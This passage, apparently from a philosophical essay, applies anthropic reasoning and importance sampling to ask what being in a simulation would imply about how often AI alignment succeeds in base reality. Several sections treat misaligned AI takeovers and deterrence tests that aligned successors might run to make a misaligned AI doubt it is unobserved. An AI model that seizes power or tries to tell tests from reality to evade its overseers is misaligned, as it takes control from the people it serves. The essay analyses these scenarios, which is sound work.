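With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, there are 9,200 populations if alignment is usual, of which 8,200 are simulated. That is about 89%. If alignment is rare, there are 3,800 populations, of which 2,800 are simulated, or about 74%. Since we started with equal odds, the chance that alignment is usual is

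$$\frac{0.891}{0.891 + 0.737} \approx 55\%$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, it is about 45%.

Under SIA, finding yourself near a transition already favours the first reality by 9,200 to 3,800, so the probability that alignment usually succeeds is about 71%. Learning that you are simulated then multiplies the odds by the ratio of 89% to 74%, which raises the probability to 75%. The SSA calculation includes only this second step.

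The second step matters less as the number of simulations grows. If both kinds of successor run ten times as many, so that $a = 100$ and $b = 10$, the chance that alignment usually succeeds falls from 55% to 50.6%. Another factor of ten lowers it to 50.06%. Nearly everybody near a transition is then simulated in both realities, so being simulated is almost no evidence about which one you are in. SIA gives about 75% in all these cases, because it uses the ratio between the numbers of simulations, which doesn't change when both are multiplied by ten.

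Under SSA, being simulated can also be very weak evidence that alignment is common rather than extremely rare. Suppose only one transition in a million ends in alignment, but each aligned successor runs a billion simulations of transitions. There are then a thousand simulated transitions for every real one, and 99.9% of people near a transition are simulated. If alignment succeeded 80% of the time instead, that share would be only slightly higher.

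So under SSA, being simulated could be good evidence about alignment if there are few simulations, but then we probably aren't in one. If there are a great many, we probably are in one, but that is no longer evidence about alignment.

### Who else belongs in the reference class?

So far the reference class has contained only people near an AI transition. The answer depends on who else we include, as in Olum's example with the chimpanzees.

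We could narrow the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom note that SSA doesn't change your credences if the class includes only observers who already share all your evidence. So if the class contains only people in transition simulations, everyone in it is simulated in both realities, and the chance that alignment usually succeeds stays at 50%.

A wider reference class can move the answer in either direction. Suppose first that ten times as many people lived before each real transition as live through it, and that nobody simulates those earlier people. Including them adds 10,000 populations to the class in each reality. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, simulated people near a transition then make up 8,200 of 19,200 populations if alignment is usual, and 2,800 of 13,800 if it is rare. The chance that alignment is usual rises from 55% to about 68%. Adding the same number of outsiders to both realities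 makes the difference in the number of simulated people matter more, so SSA's answer moves towards SIA's.

People who live *after* a transition can have the opposite effect. Suppose each aligned successor supports a million times as many people as lived through its transition, while misaligned successors support nobody. Then the reality where alignment is usual has four times as many of these later people. Almost everyone in the class lives in a flourishing future, and you don't, which would be more surprising if such futures were common. This lowers the chance that alignment is usual from 55% to about 42%, even though aligned successors run ten times as many simulations as misaligned ones.

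A misaligned AI might count as an observer too. If its copies and subsystems are conscious and belong in the reference class, it might add as many members as an aligned one. Both realities would then contain the same enormous number of outsiders.

| $a$ | $b$ | SIA | SSA, people near a transition | SSA, adding people who live under aligned successors | SSA, adding misaligned AIs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
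| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 75% | 55% | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 10 | 25% | 45% | 8% | 25% |

Each percentage is the chance that alignment usually succeeds. The last column agrees with SIA because the two realities now have almost the same total number of observers, so comparing shares of observers gives the same result as comparing numbers of them.

The column before it is a version of the doomsday argument. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that SSA favours worlds with a higher ratio of people you might be to people you know you aren't. Flourishing futures contain many people you know you aren't, so SSA counts against them. Grace's thesis, summarized in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, finds the same pattern without simulations. If the reference class includes people who have survived more dangers than we have, SSA makes it more likely that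 few civilizations reach that stage.

*SIA says AI is no big threat* also finds that SSA makes an AI explosion much less likely if AIs are in the reference class, because the explosion would create a vast number of observers unlike us. If AIs aren't in the class, SSA makes an explosion much more likely, because it would leave few later observers in the class.

It is hard to treat any of the SSA columns as a measurement of alignment in base reality. When $a = b$, aligned and misaligned simulators are equally prolific, so it isn't obvious that we should learn anything from being simulated. But the chance that alignment is usual falls from 50% to 20% if our reference class includes people in the far future but not AIs. Someone who finds this unacceptable might prefer SIA, but SIA has its own difficulty here.

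Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like you, under SIA you become certain that it does. Both of our base realities would then have infinitely many simulated people, and we couldn't say that one has 8,200 for every 2,800 in the other without choosing some way to compare infinities. We could compare how many there are in equal volumes of space, which would restore the ratio. But SIA favors worlds with *more* people in our position, and it isn't clear that it also favors worlds where the same infinite number are packed more densely.

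### When rare alignment leads to more simulations

The two-world calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in both realities. This seems reasonable for some motives. For example, an aligned successor that wants to study its own history might run the same number of simulations regardless of how many other species had failed.

When the tests are meant as deterrence, however, the number that aligned successors need depends on how many misaligned AIs they want to deter. In Matolcsi's scheme, they need more than one test for every ten real takeovers.

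Suppose aligned successors run just enough tests to reach this threshold, the tests contain conscious people, and nobody runs any other simulations. If alignment is usual, there are 200 real takeovers, and the 800 aligned successors need to run about 20 tests between them, so $a$ is 0.025. If alignment is rare, there are 800 real takeovers, and the 200 aligned successors need to run about 80 tests, so $a$ is 0.4.

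Under SIA, being in one of these tests favours the hypothesis that alignment rarely succeeds by four to one. SSA with the narrow reference class gives almost the same answer, since only about 2% of people near a transition are in a test if alignment usually succeeds, compared with about 7% if it rarely does. You would know that your simulator was aligned, because nobody else runs simulations, but you should still be about 80% confident that alignment usually fails.

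## Are simulated transitions a fair sample of real ones?

So far we have reasoned only from the fact of being simulated, but we can also see how our own transition is going. Many people think that our civilization is handling AI recklessly, or that the transition could still end well or badly. If we live in base reality, this is evidence about other civilizations, because we have no special reason to think ours is unusual. For example, *Our Reality* infers from humans being fairly typical that species like ours often build paperclip maximizers. But if we are simulated, somebody chose which transitions to run and how often, so a kind of transition that is common in simulations may be rare in base reality.

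### Running the uncertain cases more often

A commenter on the same post says a simulator could collect statistics by running history forward from the Big Bang 10^100 times and counting the endings. Or it could use importance sampling, giving more runs to situations where small changes lead to very different endings, and fewer to situations that nearly always turn out the same way.

The commenter explains this with poker. To estimate how much a poker program wins on average against other programs, you could have it play 100 million random hands, but you would learn little from watching it fold the same bad cards thousands of times. It takes less computation to start with 100,000 deals, in which the players have their private cards but no shared cards are on the table yet, and play each 100 times. If the program always folds a seven and a two of different suits, you already know the average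 result for that deal. With a king and queen of the same suit against an aggressive opponent, it sometimes wins a lot and sometimes loses a lot. So you pick the 10,000 deals with the most variable results and play each another 1,000 times. Then you look for the shared cards that make the results most variable, and so on through the hand.

After the first two rounds, you have played 20 million hands instead of 100 million. The 10,000 unpredictable deals are a tenth of all deals but account for 11 million of the hands, or 55%.

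Suppose 10% of real AI transitions are close calls, and a simulator runs each close call 100 times and each of the rest once.

| | Real transitions | Runs of each | Simulated transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Predictable transitions | 900 | 1 | 900 |

About 92% of simulated transitions are then close calls. This doesn't mislead the simulator, because it knows how often it ran each case. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on sampling, Owen (2018) says to take more samples from the important cases, "then correct for that distortion". The simulator does this by counting each run of a close call as a hundredth of a run. The 10,000 close-call runs then count as 100, against 900 for the predictable transitions, so the simulator correctly concludes that 10% of transitions are close calls. People inside a run can't make this correction, because they see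 only one run and don't know how much it counts.

One of Owen's examples shows how badly a simulation could mislead someone inside it. A software project has ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average. Owen wants to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70 days, which is about 3 in 100,000, so ordinary simulations would hardly ever show it. He instead makes the four tasks on the project's critical path four times as long, runs 200,000 projects, and corrects for the change afterwards. Those four tasks alone then take 60 days on average. A programmer living in one of these simulated projects would conclude that such projects typically take at least two months.

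The 100-to-1 ratio in the table is an illustration, and a simulator might use a much smaller one. If it just wants to estimate the overall share of transitions that end in alignment, its most efficient plan is to run each transition in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcome, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if alignment succeeds with probability $p$. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even chance and about 0.1 for a 99% chance, so a transition with an even chance should get only about five times as many runs. Close calls would then make up 36% of simulated transitions. A ratio of 100 would be efficient only if one in 40,000 of the other transitions ended unexpectedly.

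Suppose you think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of real transitions are close calls, and then you see that your own is a close call. In base reality, this observation is five times as likely if the share is 50%, so your confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50% to 83%. In a simulation with the 100-to-1 ratio, the observation is 99% likely if the share is 50% and 92% likely if it is 10%, so your confidence should rise only to 52%.

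This assumes that the simulator does the same total number of runs either way, which makes sense if it needs a certain number for accurate statistics. If it instead runs every real close call 100 times, the reality with five times as many close calls contains five times as many people in your position. The probability under SIA is then 83% again.

### Is ours really a close call?

A simulator that samples this way would learn as little from rerunning a species that is certain to build a misaligned AI as from rerunning one that is certain to succeed, so it has no special reason to pick species that fail. Importance sampling might therefore explain why our outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't explain why we are handling AI badly, unless handling it badly makes the outcome harder to predict.

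A civilization also can't easily tell from inside whether its outcome is still undecided. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes a comment by Soares, who points out that giving ourselves a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that 20% of the histories branching off from this moment succeed. Imagine 100 civilizations that each give themselves a 20% chance. Each might succeed in about 20 out of 100 reruns. Or 20 of them might always have been going to succeed and the other 80 to fail, with none able to tell which group it was in. In that case, a simulator that reran one of them would get the same ending every time, and would soon stop. Soares guesses that our own outcome is mostly settled like this. If he is right, we may feel very uncertain without being the kind of case that importance sampling favours.

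The commenter who proposed importance sampling suggests looking for coincidences. In a simulation that uses it, history should often depend on chance events that could easily have gone the other way, and more so for important matters than for trivial ones. But people pay more attention to near misses when a lot depended on them, so we would expect to notice this pattern in base reality too.

Another commenter thinks that which AI a species builds depends mostly on the species, and partly on chance events shortly before the AI arrives. Simulations that rerun those events would show how often a wise and cautious species builds a misaligned AI through bad luck, and how often a reckless one avoids doing so. Some of the simulated close calls would then involve careful species, so being in one wouldn't show that real species are careless.

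### Do simulators run reckless species more often?

*Our Reality* also suggests that we are racing to build dangerous AI because most simulated people would belong to reckless species. An AI can be misaligned in far more ways than it can be aligned with its makers. To get an adequate sample of the AIs it might meet, a paperclip maximizer therefore needs many simulations of a reckless species, which might build almost anything, but only a few of a species wise enough to build only aligned AIs.

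Suppose 900 of 1,000 real species are cautious and the other 100 are reckless. The simulator needs only one run of each cautious species, because the AI it builds follows its makers' values. Each reckless species could build any of 1,000 kinds of AI with equal probability, and the simulator wants to see every kind at least once. This takes about 7,500 runs per reckless species, because the last few kinds take a long time to turn up. Reckless species then account for 99.9% of simulated transitions but only 10% of real ones.

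This works only if the simulator wants a catalogue of possible AIs. If it only wanted to know how common a given kind is, a modest random sample would be enough, however many kinds there were. A simulator could plausibly want to cover every kind. Owen mentions that a power grid can fail in about 5,000 ways, and describes sampling methods that draw extra samples for each known way.

The kinds must also differ in ways that matter to the simulator. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews might fight and bargain in the same way. Finally, each run must continue until the AI's goals are clear, but the post expects the simulator to stop before then.

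The bias reverses if misaligned AIs are much alike and aligned ones are not. Bostrom suggests that alignment failures may all point in the same direction, which would have this effect. Suppose misaligned AIs come in only ten kinds, and any reckless species is equally likely to build each of them. The simulator then needs about 30 runs to see all ten. But if every cautious species has its own values, the simulator still needs 900 runs to learn their AIs' goals. About 97% of simulated transitions would then involve cautious species.

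If aligned AIs are rare, simulations can overrepresent the transitions that produce them. If only one transition in 1,000 ends in alignment, a simulator that wants to study 10,000 aligned AIs needs about ten million random runs. If it can recognize promising species early, it would need far fewer runs by concentrating on them. Owen discusses a form of importance sampling for cases where the sampler knows only the relative likelihoods of different cases. The most efficient sample for estimating the frequency of a rare event then contains that event half the time, whether it happens once in a thousand times or once in a billion. So alignment could succeed in half of all simulated transitions no matter how rarely it succeeds in base reality.

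The claim about reckless species also weakens the post's main argument, which depends on real species resembling us. If simulators run reckless species far more often than others, our recklessness is poor evidence about real species. In their letter to the supposed simulator, Miller and Turchin accept that biological civilizations have built aligned AIs in many branches of reality. In the example with 1,000 kinds of misaligned AI, 90% of real species build only aligned AIs, but nearly everybody in a simulation sees a species that might build almost any kind of AI.

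### Simulations that are meant to go wrong

Some simulators need to simulate failed transitions, however real transitions usually end. In a deterrence test, for example, alignment has to fail. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 real transitions end in alignment, 100 end in a takeover by a misaligned AI, and each aligned successor runs ten deterrence tests. Then there are 9,000 simulated takeovers and 100 real ones, so about 99% of the civilizations where alignment fails are in simulations run by an aligned successor.

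We saw earlier that being in such a test can be evidence that alignment usually fails, if aligned successors run only as many tests as they need. That evidence comes from the number of tests. Seeing alignment fail inside a test is not further evidence, because every test contains a failure, however often alignment fails in base reality.

The simulators might even exaggerate how badly things are going. Matolcsi suggests making some of the simulated civilizations less coordinated and worse prepared than ours, so that the tested AI suspects more competent versions of its makers exist and have succeeded. The simulators could also tamper with the AI's reasoning to make it underestimate how often alignment succeeds. If so, a real AI that arrived at a very low estimate couldn't trust it, and neither could people who had asked their AI for an estimate.

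Turchin and colleagues similarly expect catastrophe to be very likely in Fermi simulations, because a simulator who wants to find out whether a certain kind of civilization destroys itself sets up conditions under which it might. Their example is a nuclear arms race between two powers, which the simulator runs to see how often it ends in a war from which civilization can't recover. If the simulator chooses only the starting conditions and doesn't intervene afterward, the share of runs that end in such a war is a fair estimate for arms races of that kind. But every run contains an arms race, so the people inside can't conclude that most real civilizations have one.

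### Reruns of real history

We could learn more if we were in a faithful rerun of the simulator's own past. Our recklessness would then be a copy of something that really happened, so at least one real civilization would have behaved like ours. If we also knew whether the simulator was aligned, we would know whether that civilization kept its AI aligned.

Even if every simulation faithfully reran a real transition, the simulations would be a biased sample, because a transition that leaves no successor leaves nobody to rerun it. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 real civilizations are reckless and 500 are cautious, and that 400 of the reckless ones and 100 of the cautious ones leave no successor. If every successor reruns its own past once, there are 100 reruns of reckless civilizations and 400 of cautious ones, so 20% of simulated civilizations are reckless, compared with 50% of real ones. Faithful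 reruns can therefore make base reality look safer than it is, whereas deterrence tests make it look more dangerous.

Many reruns would also depart from real history. Turchin and colleagues expect that anyone who simulates their own history will run it many times with small variations. Each run matches real history until the simulator changes something, and may drift away from it afterwards. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, each changed at a random moment in the twentieth century. About half would still be unchanged in 1950, but by the twenty-first century all would have been changed, so none would be certain to match real events. The race to build AI would be among the least reliable parts of our history, especially if the simulator made the changes to see how that race might have gone.

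### What we would need to know

To correct for the bias, we would need to know how many times more often the simulator runs a transition like ours than a transition of another kind. Call this number $k$. Then

$$\text{real odds} = \frac{\text{simulated odds}}{k}$$

In the first example, the odds of a close call are 10,000 to 900 among simulated transitions and $k$ is 100, so the real odds are 100 to 900. If we knew that 92% of simulated transitions are close calls but didn't know $k$, we could infer little about the real share. It would be 92% if $k$ were 1, 10% if $k$ were 100, and about 0.1% if $k$ were 10,000. We don't know the simulated odds either, because we have seen only one transition.

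If different simulators run transitions for different purposes, we would need to know how each chooses its cases and what share of simulated people live in its simulations. We also can't correct for cases that nobody runs, because Owen's method requires every case that matters to the estimate to have some chance of appearing in the sample. A simulator that had already worked out what very cautious species do might leave them out, and the people in its simulations would have no sign that such species existed.

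We could learn more if the simulator were unsure which cases mattered. Owen describes a safeguard in which part of the sample, perhaps a tenth or a half, comes from the natural distribution. Suppose that half of all simulated transitions are a random sample of real ones, and that in the other half, any given close call is 100 times as likely to be included as any other transition. Close calls then make up 51% of simulated transitions if they are 10% of real ones, and about 75% if they are 50% of real ones. If we began by thinking these two real rates equally likely, seeing a close call would raise our confidence in the 50% rate to 59%, compared with 52% without the random half and 83% in base reality.

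## Can people inside a simulation learn anything about the world outside it?

Even if we knew how the simulator chose its cases, we would still be using facts about our own world to reason about a different one. The estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do assumes the physics we measure. We base our guesses about what a misaligned AI would want on AIs that humans might build, and our guesses about what would restrain an aligned successor on human ethics. If our world is a simulation, any of this could be false of base reality. Turchin and colleagues attribute this circularity objection to Danila Medvedev, who argued that people in a simulation can't infer anything about its creators.

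### Either we are simulated or we aren't

Bostrom replies that we can reason from both possibilities. If we are in a simulation, base reality permits simulations, since it contains at least one. If we aren't, our evidence about computing describes base reality, and the original argument holds. Either way, at least one of his three options is true.

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) argues that this reply recovers less than it seems to. We might be simulated even though almost nobody else is, because the outside world might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. It follows only that we are simulated *or* one of the three options holds, which doesn't settle how confident we should be that we are simulated. Birch changes Bostrom's junk DNA example to show why. Suppose somebody tells you that 60% of people carry the DNA, but only people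 without it reliably hear the true figure. If you carry it, the real share could be anything, so the report gives you no reason to be at least 60% sure that you do.

Bostrom's reply helps even less with alignment. We have been assuming that we live in a transition simulation, so only his first possibility applies, and we can infer from it only that somebody in base reality can run simulations. If our simulation is deliberate, we can still conclude that somebody survived a transition, but we can't tell whether the survivor was aligned.

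The computers we have built may set a lower limit on the computing power outside. Birch considers the suggestion that a computer running our world must be at least as powerful as any computer inside it. This seems right for the computers we have built, but our physics could also permit computers too powerful for the simulator to run, perhaps one the size of a planet. The simulator only has to supply the computing that we actually use, and Bostrom points out that simulators could step in to stop a simulated civilization from using too much.

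Aaronson gives an example of a more informative discovery in *On whether we're living in a simulation*. If physics here turned out to be uncomputable, meaning no ordinary computer could reproduce it, we would learn that anything simulating our world must be able to do something ordinary computers can't. We still wouldn't know whether we were simulated, because the universe running the simulation could have uncomputable physics too.

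Being wrong about computing power changes the odds that our simulator is aligned only if it changes $a/b$. If aligned and misaligned successors can both run only a thousandth as many simulations as we thought, $a/b$ stays the same. It changes if a shortage of computing power reduces one number by a larger factor than the other. In the earlier example, each aligned successor runs a trillion deterrence tests and each misaligned one runs 1,000 simulations of its makers, so the simulator is almost certainly aligned. If no successor can run more than 1,000 simulations, $a$ and $b$ are both about 1,000, and the aligned share falls to 25%.

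### Dreams and alien simulators

Turchin and colleagues answer Medvedev with a thought experiment in which an apparently omniscient alien tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth, and if it isn't, you are dreaming about it. Either way you are dreaming, even though you can't normally trust what you hear in dreams.

This shows that unreliable evidence can sometimes support a conclusion about its own unreliability. But suppose the alien adds that it is raining outside your bedroom. If you are dreaming the alien, you have no reason to believe its weather report. The claim that we are simulated is like the alien's first statement, and the claim that alignment usually fails in base reality is like the weather report.

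Turchin and colleagues, who count alien simulators as well as our descendants, also offer a version of the simulation argument that relies less on conditions on Earth. They argue that either we live in a simulation, or simulations are absent or extremely rare throughout the universe (or the multiverse, if there is one). They rely on the general idea that technology makes computation cheaper, rather than extrapolating from the history of our computers, and on the idea that cheap imitations outnumber expensive originals. For example, most people have seen many nuclear explosions on a screen but none in real life.

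We know of only one technological civilization, so even the claim about cheaper computation generalizes from Earth. It is still a weaker assumption than Bostrom's, and it lets the argument cover simulators whose physics differs completely from ours. But the simulator could then be almost anyone. Turchin and colleagues compare us to characters in a computer game full of dragons, made by a civilization that has none. A dragon in the game might correctly suspect that it lives in one and still be badly wrong about its makers. Allowing for alien simulators makes it more likely that we are simulated, but it makes our world a poorer guide to how AI transitions go outside the simulation.

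### Must a useful simulation resemble what it models?

A simulator can't learn about real civilizations by simulating something unlike them. *Our Reality* uses this idea to explain why our world is so complex, and a commenter there suggests that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Preston Greene's related argument that a simulation loses its value for studying real civilizations if its inhabitants prove by experiment that they are simulated and then behave differently from real people.

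This is a good reply to the claim that we can know nothing about the outside, but it only covers simulations run to learn about real worlds. Turchin and colleagues also list simulations of merely possible civilizations and of impossible fantasy worlds. Even a research simulation only has to be accurate about whatever the simulator is studying. Someone who wants to know which AI a species will build could get the stars wrong or use simpler physics, as long as the simulated species made the same decisions as the real one would. And a perfect model of an unusual case would still mislead us about typical ones, because of the biased sampling already discussed.

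We can ask what has to be true outside for each conclusion to hold.

| Conclusion | What it requires of base reality |
|---|---|
| Somebody survived an AI transition | A successor built our simulation on purpose |
| Most people like us are simulated | Computing is plentiful, and somebody uses it to simulate people like us |
| Our simulator is probably of a particular type | We are roughly right about successors' motives and about how transitions end |
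| What we see here shows how hard alignment usually is | Species have minds like ours and find AI about as hard to control |

The last requirement is much stronger than anything in the bare simulation argument. A species whose members all share one simple goal, which they can write in a sentence, might easily build an AI that pursues it. That species might then simulate quarrelsome creatures like us because it finds them interesting, and our difficulties would tell us little about it.

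Suppose you start out undecided about whether AI is hard to control in base reality. You then see evidence that is nine times as likely if control is hard in our world as if it is easy. If the simulator copied the difficulty from outside, you should be 90% sure that control is hard there. If there is only an even chance that it copied the difficulty, and it otherwise made control hard or easy at random, you should be 70% sure. If the chance of copying is one in ten, you should be only 54% sure.

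Some of our evidence about AI may carry over to the world outside better than our evidence about stars or mountains, because a program run inside a simulation is still a program. If the simulator computes our AI systems step by step, and we train one that ends up with a goal we didn't want, then anyone outside who trained the same program in exactly the same way would get the same result. We still wouldn't know whether anyone outside builds AI this way. The simulator could also fake our AIs' behavior without running them, in which case even this evidence would be unreliable.

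### Starting from our own picture of the world

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simulation argument. In the first, we start from our standard picture of the world, add a future full of simulated people, and conclude that we can't tell which of the people in the picture we are. In the second, we consider, without assuming the standard picture is right, how likely other pictures were before we observed anything, and whether we have neglected some that fit our observations equally well.

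Carlsmith thinks the first kind fails. Imagine waking up in a white room with a number on your hand. A sign says that there are ten people in such rooms, nine of them simulated, and that everybody got a number at random. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% sure that you are simulated. Now suppose the sign says that the nine simulated people are squids and the real one is human. You see that you have human hands, so if you believe the sign, you should conclude that you are real.

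Our standard picture is more like the second sign. We build it from what we see, down to the books on our shelves, and then add future simulations. Our descendants won't know exactly which books you owned, so nobody in their simulations will see your shelf. If the picture is accurate, you can tell that you are one of the real people in it.

Carlsmith admits that this is a silly way to prove that you are real, but explaining what is wrong with it requires the second kind of argument. If a world contains one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, your exact bookshelf will turn up in one of the ten. Before you look at the shelf, it is no more likely to be in the real century than in any one of the simulated ones. So when you see it, you should give the real century only a tenth of your confidence in worlds of this kind.

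The second kind of argument avoids the circularity objection because it doesn't treat what we see as a report about base reality, but it depends on how likely we think various worlds are before we see anything. For alignment, we would have to compare the likelihood of worlds where control is hard and simulators depict it as easy with that of worlds where control is easy and simulators depict it as hard. The calculation above relies on an assumption of this kind, the chance that the simulator copied the difficulty.

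Carlsmith is wary of the second kind too. People can disagree about which worlds are similar enough to compare, and any world, however odd, can seem more probable than an ordinary one if it contains enough simulations. SIA has a similar problem in the presumptuous philosopher case.

### Reasoning as if we were real

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, proposes avoiding circularity in the use of our ordinary evidence by first supposing that we are not simulated. Under that supposition, our evidence describes base reality, and we can use it to estimate how many simulated people like us there will be for each real one. Thomas shows that the odds that we are simulated should be at least as high as this expected ratio.

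In Thomas's example, if we are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio is 10. We can check the result by giving each possibility a weight:

| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| We are real, and nobody simulates people like us | 9 |
| We are real, and there are 100 simulated people for each real one | 1 |
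| We are simulated in a world of the second kind | 100 |

The odds that we are simulated are 100 to 10, or ten to one, although simulations would probably never happen if we were real.

Carlsmith objects that we needn't keep the 9-to-1 ratio once we see what it implies. We could keep 90% on the first row and divide the remaining 10% between the other two in the ratio 1 to 100. We would then be only about 10% sure that we are simulated, but we would have to believe that if we are real, the chance that anybody will simulate people like us is about 0.1%, not 10%. We can't determine which adjustment to make by counting people.

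This disagreement is about whether we are simulated, which we are taking for granted. But we can extend Thomas's method to ask what base reality is like if we are. For each possible base reality $w$, let $N_w$ be the number of simulated people in our apparent position for each real one. Then

$$P(w \mid \text{simulated}) \propto P(w \mid \text{real}) \times N_w$$

So we first ask what we should believe on our evidence if we were real, and then give more weight to base realities with more simulated people like us. Suppose that if we were real, we would be 70% sure that alignment is rare and 30% sure that it is usual. Suppose also, as in the earlier case, that aligned successors run ten simulations each and misaligned ones run one. There are then 8.2 simulated transitions for each real one if alignment is usual and 2.8 if it is rare. The weights are $0.3 \times 8.2 = 2.46$ for usual and $0.7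 \times 2.8 = 1.96$ for rare, so if we are simulated, the chance that alignment is usual is about 56%.

This lets us use evidence from our own world without assuming that we live in base reality. But it only covers base realities that contain some real people in our apparent position. If aliens with different physics simulate us and no real humans exist, we can't form the ratio, because it requires real people in our position. Thomas gets only a minimum for the odds of being simulated because the weights can leave out possibilities like this. If half of our confidence should go to such alien worlds, and we have no idea how often alignment succeeds in them, the 56% falls to about 53%. The circularity objection still applies in full to those worlds.

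We would also still need to know $a$ and $b$. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, asks why we should be entitled to any views about the aims of people running simulations, or even assume that such people exist. Schwarz asks this as part of an argument that we probably aren't simulated, but the question is equally hard for someone who thinks we are. It is easier to defend the assumption that simulators have motives nearly any agent would have, such as wanting to know about rivals, than the assumption that they are nostalgic or interested in philosophy. Unfortunately, these widely shared motives are also the least useful for working out whether the simulator is aligned.

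### Do real and simulated people have the same evidence?

Brian Weatherson raised a different worry about Bostrom's argument, which Thomas considers at length. On some theories, your evidence is what you know, not just how things appear to you. A real person knows that they have eyeballs. If a simulated person only seems to have eyeballs, the two have different evidence, even though they can't tell the difference by introspection. The real person's evidence then supports the conclusion that they are real, and we can't treat the two as interchangeable.

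One answer is that a person in a rich enough simulation does have eyeballs, because in their language the word refers to the simulated organs they see with. Thomas therefore uses a harder example. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably only make it look that way, since simulating billions of years of empty space would be wasteful. We could count only the simulated people whose worlds really are vast and lifeless, but there may be very few of them. Counting everyone whose world looks that way would ignore evidence that a real person has.

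Thomas tentatively suggests three ways out. We could say that evidence is only how things appear, so real and simulated people have the same evidence. Or we could keep the other theory of evidence but deny that anyone in our position knows that the universe is vast, because appearances like ours are more common among simulated people. Or we could accept that a real person knows this but still think it reasonable for them to be unsure, given how often people with the same appearances are wrong. The second seems the most natural. If you knew that most banknotes like yours were forgeries, you wouldn't know that yours was genuine just by looking at it, even if it was.

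Even if Weatherson is right, only real people can use his objection, because someone who assumes they are simulated can't appeal to knowledge that only real people have. The objection may therefore lower the chance that we are in a transition simulation, but it doesn't settle what would follow about alignment if we were.

### Counting in an infinite universe

All these calculations use ratios, which may be undefined in an infinite universe. Suppose aligned and misaligned successors each run infinitely many simulations. If we list them alternately, one aligned and one misaligned, the aligned share is a half. If we instead list two misaligned simulations after each aligned one, we still include every simulation, but the aligned share is a third.

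Bostrom proposes choosing the order by imagining a growing sphere in base reality, centered on the computer that runs our simulation. As the sphere grows, we track what fraction of the observations inside it are of the kind we care about. If that fraction settles to a fixed value, we use that value. He points out that we need some rule like this whether or not anyone runs simulations, because in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, and a scientific theory can only predict which ones are common. Turchin and colleagues suggest counting only within the observable universe, or whatever corresponds to it in base reality.

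Under Bostrom's rule, the odds that our simulator is aligned can still be defined in an infinite universe, provided that aligned and misaligned successors are spread evenly enough for the fraction to converge as the sphere grows. But we can't draw that sphere from inside a simulation, so we have to assume that space outside works in a way that suits the rule. The rule is also less help in deciding which of two infinite base realities we live in. It gives the fraction of observers in our position within each, which is enough for SSA but doesn't solve SIA's problem with infinite totals.

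### Is there a chance of being one copy rather than another?

Suppose the universe contains several people whose experiences are exactly like yours, some in simulations run by aligned successors and some in simulations run by misaligned ones. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that, contrary to what we have assumed, there is no correct probability for being in one group or the other.

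Adlam contrasts this with ordinary uncertainty about where or when you are. If you wake up without an alarm, you may not know the time, but your body determined when you woke, and you can estimate how long people like you tend to sleep. With exact copies, no process placed you in one of them. A full description of every copy and its surroundings leaves no further physical fact about which one is you, so the probability you assign to being a particular copy can't be right or wrong. Any consistent way of dividing your confidence among the copies is reasonable, including being nearly certain that you are the real one.

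Adlam argues that we can't recover the usual odds by asking how you should bet, because the answer depends on what you want rather than on what you should believe. Suppose 99 of 100 copies are simulated. If all 100 bet that they are simulated, 99 win, so you should bet that way if you care about how many copies win. But if you only care about the money of the one in base reality, you should bet on being real.

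A commenter on *Our Reality* reaches a similar view from decision theory. The commenter thinks you can assign probabilities to possible worlds, but not to being at a particular place within one, because all copies of your mind in a world make the same decision and shape that world together. Turchin and colleagues mention a related idea, that a mind is wherever its computation happens, just as the number 12 is wherever there are 12 apples. They reply that it still matters whether you are in a simulation if its owners might intervene.

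If Adlam is right, there may be no uniquely reasonable answer to who runs our simulation when exact copies of us live under both kinds of simulator. Her argument doesn't apply directly to people whose experiences differ, as they would in most simulations. It also doesn't rule out reasonable probabilities for how AI transitions usually end, because that question is about which world exists, not where we are in it.

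We can redo the two-world calculation on this basis by replacing the evidence "I am simulated" with "at least one simulated person has exactly my experiences". If each simulated transition has a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a person, the chance that at least one exists is about 0.82% if alignment is usual (8,200 simulations) and 0.28% if it is rare (2,800 simulations). Starting from equal odds, the chance that alignment is usual is then about 75%, the same as under SIA. But if each simulation has a one-in-a-hundred chance, such a person almost certainly exists in both cases, and the figure goes back to 50%. The same happens if the universe is so large that every possible experience occurs in some simulation, whichever way most AI transitions end.

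## How much should this change a forecast of our own AI transition?

So far we have mostly assumed that we live in a transition simulation. We can't assume that when we forecast our own AI transition, so the argument should affect our forecast only as much as we think we are likely to be simulated.

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 66% chance that the arrival of superhuman AI is closely connected with our being in a simulation. Like Tallinn, Alexander thinks simulated people cluster around this period, while real people are spread across history. The closer you are to the AI transition, in time or through your work, the stronger your evidence that you are simulated. Alexander thinks the blog's average reader is closer to it than 99.99% of people who have ever lived. For someone who lives far from any AI industry and has no interest in AI, that distance is some evidence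 against being simulated, though living in this period is still evidence for it.

A critic replied that this coincidence has an ordinary explanation, because the same curiosity leads people to read about simulations and to go into AI research. Turchin and colleagues similarly advise comparing yourself only with people who could wonder whether they are simulated, which rules out 17th-century peasants.

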